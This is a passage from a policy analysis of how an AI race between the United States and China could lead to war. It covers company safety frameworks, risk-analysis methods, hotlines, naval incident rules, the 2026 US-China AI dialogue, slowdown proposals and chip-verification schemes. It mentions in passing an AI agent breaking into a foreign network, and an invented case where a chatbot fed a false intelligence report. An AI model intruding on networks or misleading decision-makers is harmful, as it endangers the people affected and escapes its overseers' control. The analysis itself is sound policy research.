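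When a company takes military contracts, a rival state factors the company's progress into its war planning. If the company turns down a contract, a competitor may take it, so refusing has more effect if several companies refuse or the company has no close substitute.

Public statements are the easiest thing to change. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official who reads that has less reason to believe that American companies only want to sell software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, states that framing AI progress as an adversarial race serves no nation's population.

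One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks industry could make the race less intense with very easy steps, such as sharing more information about incidents, but is less certain about what would work internationally.

Chin calls such measures "less relevant" here, though he considers work on developers necessary but insufficient for AI risks in general. That seems right. The United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan even if every AI company behaved impeccably. But developers can make the race less alarming, and when one of their AI agents breaks into a foreign network, they may be the only people who can quickly explain what happened.

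### What current codes and frameworks cover

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code, released on 10 July 2025, for companies that make general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The examples given range from major accidents to economic security and the concentration of power, but do not include war or relations between states.

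A company could try to add war under "public security", one of the code's broad types of risk. War after an AI race can develop quickly, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse and start from a small number of events, all features that the code associates with systemic risk. But the code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and in Chin's pathway the danger comes from the competition to build them. The code's remedies would not suit the risk of war either. A company that finds a risk unacceptable can add safeguards or keep the model off the market, but withdrawing one model does not end a race.

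The code does cover a few ways AI could worsen a crisis. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes attempts to distort the beliefs of "high-stakes decision-makers", so it would apply to a model that helped someone deceive a president during a standoff. But the EU's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

AI companies' own frameworks have a similar gap. Chin reviewed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 and found that they generally assess what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as areas of consensus that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that the risks they cover vary. Companies keep revising these documents, but any version that sorts risks by model capability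 will have no obvious category for instability between states. A framework can also let a company loosen its requirements in response to competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight sections on risks, from criminal use of AI-generated content to the loss of human autonomy, but none on instability between states. Its chapter on risk management discusses competition between countries as a pressure that may lead governments to skimp on safety, especially if they think others are doing so. The survey of 272 experts defines "competitive dynamics" as a race that makes unsafe and error-prone AI systems more likely. Both treat the race mainly as a cause of unsafe AI, although the survey includes a comment that competitive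 pressure might worsen geopolitical tensions.

The omission is reasonable in a code for companies. A developer asked to estimate the chance of war over Taiwan would be guessing, and the guess might be self-serving. That leaves the task to governments, which have diplomats and secret intelligence but also have a stake in the answer.

### Methods for a risk that nobody can measure

For risks with feedback and cascades, Chin lists Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. The analyst starts with the loss to avoid, here a war, then diagrams who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. In the invented case, a president commands an admiral, who commands a captain, and reports go back up the chain.

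For each order, the analyst asks how it could do harm. Someone might fail to give it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or end it at the wrong moment. For example, an order to hold fire might reach a captain after he has fired, or an order to board a ship might be based on a false report. The analyst then looks for the causes of these failures and writes rules to block them, such as requiring a particular commander to read the original intelligence before anyone boards a nuclear power's ship.

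STPA suits this hazard well because it needs no probabilities. In the case of the Chinese ship, it could have shown that the weak point was that commanders saw a standard report but not the chatbot behind it. But STPA works best when somebody can redesign the whole system, and here each government controls only its own half. It also doesn't help when a government wants a war.

Scenario exercises test how people would act in a crisis. For example, officials might act out a collision at sea, complicated by a fake video and a faulty intelligence report, and find out who lacks the authority to call whom and how long an answer takes. In 1983, the American secretary of defence secretly took part in a war game, Proud Prophet, that ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. The political scientist Paul Bracken writes that the game helped turn officials against plans for limited nuclear strikes. However,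 an exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, and players may remember a vivid scenario as a likely one.

Warning indicators could show whether the danger is growing. Kempkey and colleagues name five factors that recur across their pathways: the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities and the erosion of norms. They propose these factors as research priorities, but some would also work as indicators. A ministry could track how often officers from the two sides meet, how many days a protest note goes unanswered and how many minutes military procedures allow for checking an alarm.

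Warning indicators can mislead the governments that collect them. In the early 1980s, under Operation RYAN, the Soviet Union ordered its intelligence officers abroad to watch for signs of a Western nuclear attack. Officers in London had to report lights on late in government offices and changes in the price paid to blood donors, though British donors were not paid. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, the officers did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. A ministry today could make the same mistake faster if it used an AI system that always found signs of hostility when told to look for them.

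### Two policies in three futures

Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from policies instead of a forecast. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, look for the futures where it does badly, and then try to improve it. They usually simulate thousands of futures on a computer, but three are enough to show the idea.

Suppose the United States is choosing between a broad ban on selling chips to China and narrow controls on military uses, combined with talks. The invented scores below combine the danger of war with other harm to American security, and lower is better. "Regret" is how much worse a policy scores in a given future than the other policy.

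| Future | Broad ban | Narrow controls and talks | Regret: ban | Regret: narrow controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is not racing, but a ban would make it start | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| China is racing, and a lead would last | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Both are racing, but neither can keep a lead | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

The greatest regret is 40 for the ban and 20 for the narrow controls, so a cautious government could choose the narrow controls without knowing which future is coming. If it considered the first and third futures equally likely, the ban would be better on average only when the probability of the second was above about 58 per cent.

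The result depends on the scores. If a lasting Chinese lead under the narrow controls were scored 80 instead of 50, the greatest regret for those controls would rise to 50 and the ban would look safer. The exercise therefore shows that much of the argument between hawks and sceptics is about how bad it would be to fall behind, but it doesn't settle that argument.

It can also help the government find a better policy, such as beginning with narrow controls and widening them if China started pooling its computing power for a national AGI project. If this policy lowered the score in the second future from 50 to 40 and changed nothing else, the greatest regret would fall to 10. The government would have to notice the change in time, and it might miss a secret project.

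### When a measure creates a new risk

ISO warns that treating one risk can introduce others, and US chip export controls are an example. They slow China's military use of AI, which makes a sudden Chinese lead less likely. But they also give Chinese officials evidence of American hostility and leave China with less to lose if a war stopped chip production in Taiwan.

A small side effect can outweigh the benefit. In the earlier example of two states with 20 serious incidents a year, the risk of war over ten years was 9.5 per cent. Suppose chip controls cut the separate risk of a war over a sudden Chinese lead by 2 percentage points. That gain disappears if the controls raise the chance that any one incident leads to war from 0.05 per cent to just over 0.06 per cent. No government could detect a change that small, so officials could sincerely believe the controls had made their country safer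 even if they had made war more likely.

Other measures also reduce one risk while raising another. Secrecy protects AI models from theft, but it also hides a country's progress from a rival, which may then imagine something worse than the truth. Extra checks before a military operation prevent mistaken boardings, but they slow the response to a real attack.

Before adopting a measure, officials can at least write down what they expect it to do and what it might damage. For a chip ban, they could estimate how much it will reduce China's chip supply and list the contacts with Chinese officers that they want to keep. If a year later Chinese factories have made up the shortfall and the contacts have ended, officials will have grounds to change the policy before an incident occurs.

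## What governments can do to lower tension and contain incidents

To keep an AI race from ending in war, governments could slow the race so that relations deteriorate less. They could also prevent dangerous incidents between their armed forces, or make it easier to contain any that occur.

Governments don't need to know the trigger in advance to prevent incidents or stop escalation. A rule that keeps warships apart prevents collisions even if no analyst could predict which ships would be involved, and a direct line between two leaders can help after a collision, a hack or a false intelligence report.

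In the earlier, invented example of two states with 20 serious incidents a year, the risk of war over ten years was 9.5 per cent. Rules that cut the number of incidents to eight a year would lower it to 3.9 per cent. If better communication also halved the chance that an incident leads to war, the risk would fall to 2 per cent. But such measures do little to restrain a government that wants to fight before its rival grows stronger. Weakening that motive would require changing the race itself.

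### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had time to think and translators could work from written text. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

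Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war against their Arab allies.

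Johnson's message was easier to believe because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see where its aircraft went. A hotline is less useful when the receiver cannot check what the sender says. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter regarded as a lie.

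A hotline can also carry threats. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to warn Johnson that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The war ended soon afterwards, but nobody can say whether the hotline prevented a larger one. Leaders did use it at dangerous moments, and it was much faster than their earlier means of communication.

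### Rules for ships that meet

There is better evidence for rules at sea, because someone counted the incidents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires captains to keep clear of ships they are watching, signal their intentions in an agreed code, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Officers from both navies also met each year to discuss complaints in private.

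The usual figures are more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The agreement may not explain the whole fall, because relations had also improved in 1972 for other reasons. But by 1983 relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban missile crisis, so that improvement cannot easily explain why incidents were still well below their old level. The figures are American counts, and they depend on what officers considered an incident.

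The rules worked less well when a government wanted an incident. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow claimed the waters and objected to the Americans passing through them.

The United States and China have weaker arrangements. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 commits them to meetings, and in 2014 they added non-binding rules for encounters between their naval ships. Those rules would not have covered the coastguard cutter and fishing boat in the invented case, which is a serious gap because China relies heavily on its coastguard in disputed waters.

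### When nobody answers

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after the balloon had drifted across the United States. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

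In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2001, American diplomats struggled to reach Chinese officials in the first hours after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided near Hainan.

A government may refuse to answer a crisis call for several reasons. Refusing is an easy way to show anger, and a leader who has just promised to punish the other side may not want to be seen talking to it. The official who receives the call may not know what happened, or may lack the authority to say anything. China's defence minister does not command its forces, and senior officials may want to agree on a position before anyone speaks to Washington. Chinese officials have also worried that crisis channels would make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage more of them. A government that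 is deliberately raising the risk, as Schelling described, would lose some of its leverage by calming its opponent.

Most of these reasons are strongest in a crisis. In the earlier example of nine calm years and one crisis year, the crisis year had twice as many incidents, and each was ten times as likely to lead to war. Suppose a working channel halves the chance that an incident leads to war:

| When the channel works | Chance of war within ten years |
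|---|---|
| Never | 25.2% |
| Only in the nine calm years | 21.7% |
| Only in the crisis year | 17.3% |
| Always | 13.5% |

A hotline between two governments does more good in one year of use during a crisis than in nine years of use in calm times. Regular meetings may still help by making officers more willing to talk when relations are bad, but the number of meetings is a poor guide to whether anyone will answer a call. The two governments could instead agree in advance that taking a call concedes nothing, and that whoever answers may just listen and promise to call back.

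China restored the cancelled military talks after President Biden met President Xi Jinping in November 2023. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. It reported fewer afterwards. The talks may have helped. Xi may also have decided to calm relations, which could have led to both the talks and the safer flying.

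Military contacts between China and the United States grew again in 2026. The two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials discussed this work for two days in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in October. Progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

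### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, mentions that promise while discussing a broader one that the Trump administration announced two years later. The 2024 statement probably required neither side to give up much, since neither was known to want automated launches. It could still be useful in a crisis, when officers might otherwise fear that a computer controlled the other side's missiles. But it included no way to check that either side was complying.

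After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China said that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The White House did not confirm this, according to an analysis cited by CBS News. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first dialogue under Trump took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

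Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both official texts. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI) to "artificial intelligence", and his government uses it for the technology in general. The accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differed more:

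| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Result in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text, however, used "AI" throughout. The dispute over the name probably matters little, but a disagreement about which events to report would matter.

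The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again within the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether officials met that day. The known results from November are from the presidents' own meeting, and are known mostly through Bessent's description of it on television. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military AI. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, but did not mention military operations.

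TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major", and whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Involving a human is also a weak safeguard if that person trusts the machine. In the Chinese ship case, an analyst sent the false report and commanders prepared the boarding, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's rule. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

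### What would count as an AI incident?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question about nuclear accidents. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their warning systems that could create the same risk. These rules would give an officer a fair idea of when to send a message.

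The AI channel has no public definition of this kind. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain what would happen after an alert.

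Staffing could be a particular problem because economic officials led the talks that produced the channel. A Treasury official who learns that a Chinese company's AI agent is loose in a Pentagon network may not be able to reach the officers deciding how to respond. A quarrel over tariffs could also disrupt talks on AI if both are part of the same negotiation.

The channel will also depend on how quickly companies tell their governments about such incidents, because an alert is much less convincing once the victim has found the intruder. To make the channel credible, each government would need to require its companies to report incidents within hours.

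In Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent describes the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and exchange methods for testing advanced models. Exchanging those methods could make some accidents less likely and could help technical staff in both countries get to know one another before they need to discuss an incident.

### Slowing development

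In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to the news agency ANI, his essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* describes the aim as giving safety measures time to catch up.

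A slowdown could also lower the risk of war, because in Fearon's model a declining state has no reason to attack a rival that gains strength gradually enough. With the figures used earlier, the declining state would still attack if the rival's rise took four equal yearly steps, but not if it took five. A small slowdown might therefore fail to prevent an attack, and no government knows how large a slowdown would be needed.

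The effect of slowing AI development would depend on who slowed down. If only American companies did, Chinese officials would have less reason to fear a sudden American lead, but American officials would worry more about China. If both countries slowed equally, the existing gap would change more gradually.

Amodei also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, so that the democracies have the "breathing room" to slow down safely. China's government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, according to Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted by CBS News. After Amodei's remarks, China's Foreign Ministry complained that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance.

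The Chinese objection has some merit, because a slowdown combined with a policy of preserving the American lead would require China to accept second place. But China could still gain from a slowdown. If the leader in AI can use its systems to build better ones, an unrestrained race could widen the gap much faster than a slow one. Whether this argument convinces Chinese officials probably depends on whether the United States offers anything in return, such as looser chip controls.

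The Trump administration rejects a slowdown for a similar reason. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it". Gulf News says that Trump sees a slowdown as a strategic concession, but that the race argument can make any safeguard look like a threat to national security.

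Some researchers therefore look for measures that don't require a bargain. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, suggests sharing advice on cybersecurity, cooperating against terrorists who misuse AI, and opening technical talks between lower-level officials. These steps could prevent some accidents, but they would not stop either country from racing.

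China has proposed a global pact on AI governance, though Xi Jinping has not explained how it would work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### What an inspector could check

Neither government is likely to slow down if the other can cheat unnoticed. Inspectors could check some of the equipment that developers need, though they could not watch every programmer.

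The most advanced AI chips are the easiest place to start, because only a few companies can make them. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory, and inspectors could count the chips at declared data centres. Large sites are also hard to hide. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, a site with 100,000 of them uses 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A government could still spread its chips over many small sites, or claim that a large site was serving ordinary customers.

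Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, compare their fingerprints with the log and repeat small parts of the training to check that the log was genuine. They would not have to take the model away to learn whether a run had broken the agreed rules.

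Random checks can catch cheating without covering every chip. If a developer secretly uses 5 per cent of a large site's chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 60 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was misused. But she can sample only the chips she knows about, so she would miss hidden or smuggled ones.

Other commitments would be harder to verify. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, so a limit on computing power becomes less strict over time. Developers can copy a finished model onto other machines. An inspector checking that humans control an army's weapons could read its procedures and watch an exercise, but the army could change its software the next day.

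The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose a state's weaknesses. A list of data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone planning the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. Governments could reduce this danger by using equipment that confirms compliance without revealing much else, though both sides would have to trust it.

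Limits on very large training runs are the most promising kind of slowdown to verify. The promises Biden, Trump and Xi have made about human control would still depend mostly on each government's interest in keeping command of its own weapons.

### Does a strong lead keep the peace?

Many American officials think the United States can best prevent a war by staying ahead. Bessent has said American AI companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China", but he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region.

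Fearon's model, in which sudden shifts in strength and disagreements about it cause wars, not inequality itself, partly supports their view. An established, visible lead could therefore be fairly safe even if the race to gain it was dangerous.

The early Cold War offers mixed evidence about the effects of a technological lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and it did not go to war with the Soviet Union. But its monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Both sides had far less experience managing nuclear crises than they later gained, so the case does not show what effect an AI lead would have today.

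The two views make different predictions. If an American lead keeps the peace, Chinese forces should become more cautious as it widens and bolder as it narrows. If restraint does more to keep the peace, incidents should become more common or harder to settle when Washington tightens its controls, even if that widens its lead.

The evidence does not clearly favour either view. The two-year rise in risky intercepts began in autumn 2021, about a year before the October 2022 chip controls, so the controls cannot have started it. The number of risky intercepts fell after the November 2023 summit, although Washington had tightened the controls only a month earlier. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. China objected, but the meeting and the talks in Shanghai went ahead.

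Those episodes suggest that new chip controls do not automatically make incidents more common or end military contacts, but the episodes do not show that the American lead kept the peace. In 2023 the presidents were working to improve relations, and that may have mattered more than the controls.

Chip controls are also a poor test because they can widen the American lead and anger China at the same time. A surprise that changes the lead without a hostile act by either government would be more informative. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, for example, suddenly made the American lead look smaller. Researchers could compare the months before and after the release by counting risky intercepts and examining China's response to American protests and the use of military channels. If China acted more boldly after the release, that would support the case for a strong lead, while no change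 would weaken it. One release could not settle the question, but similar results after several such surprises would be better evidence than either government has offered so far.
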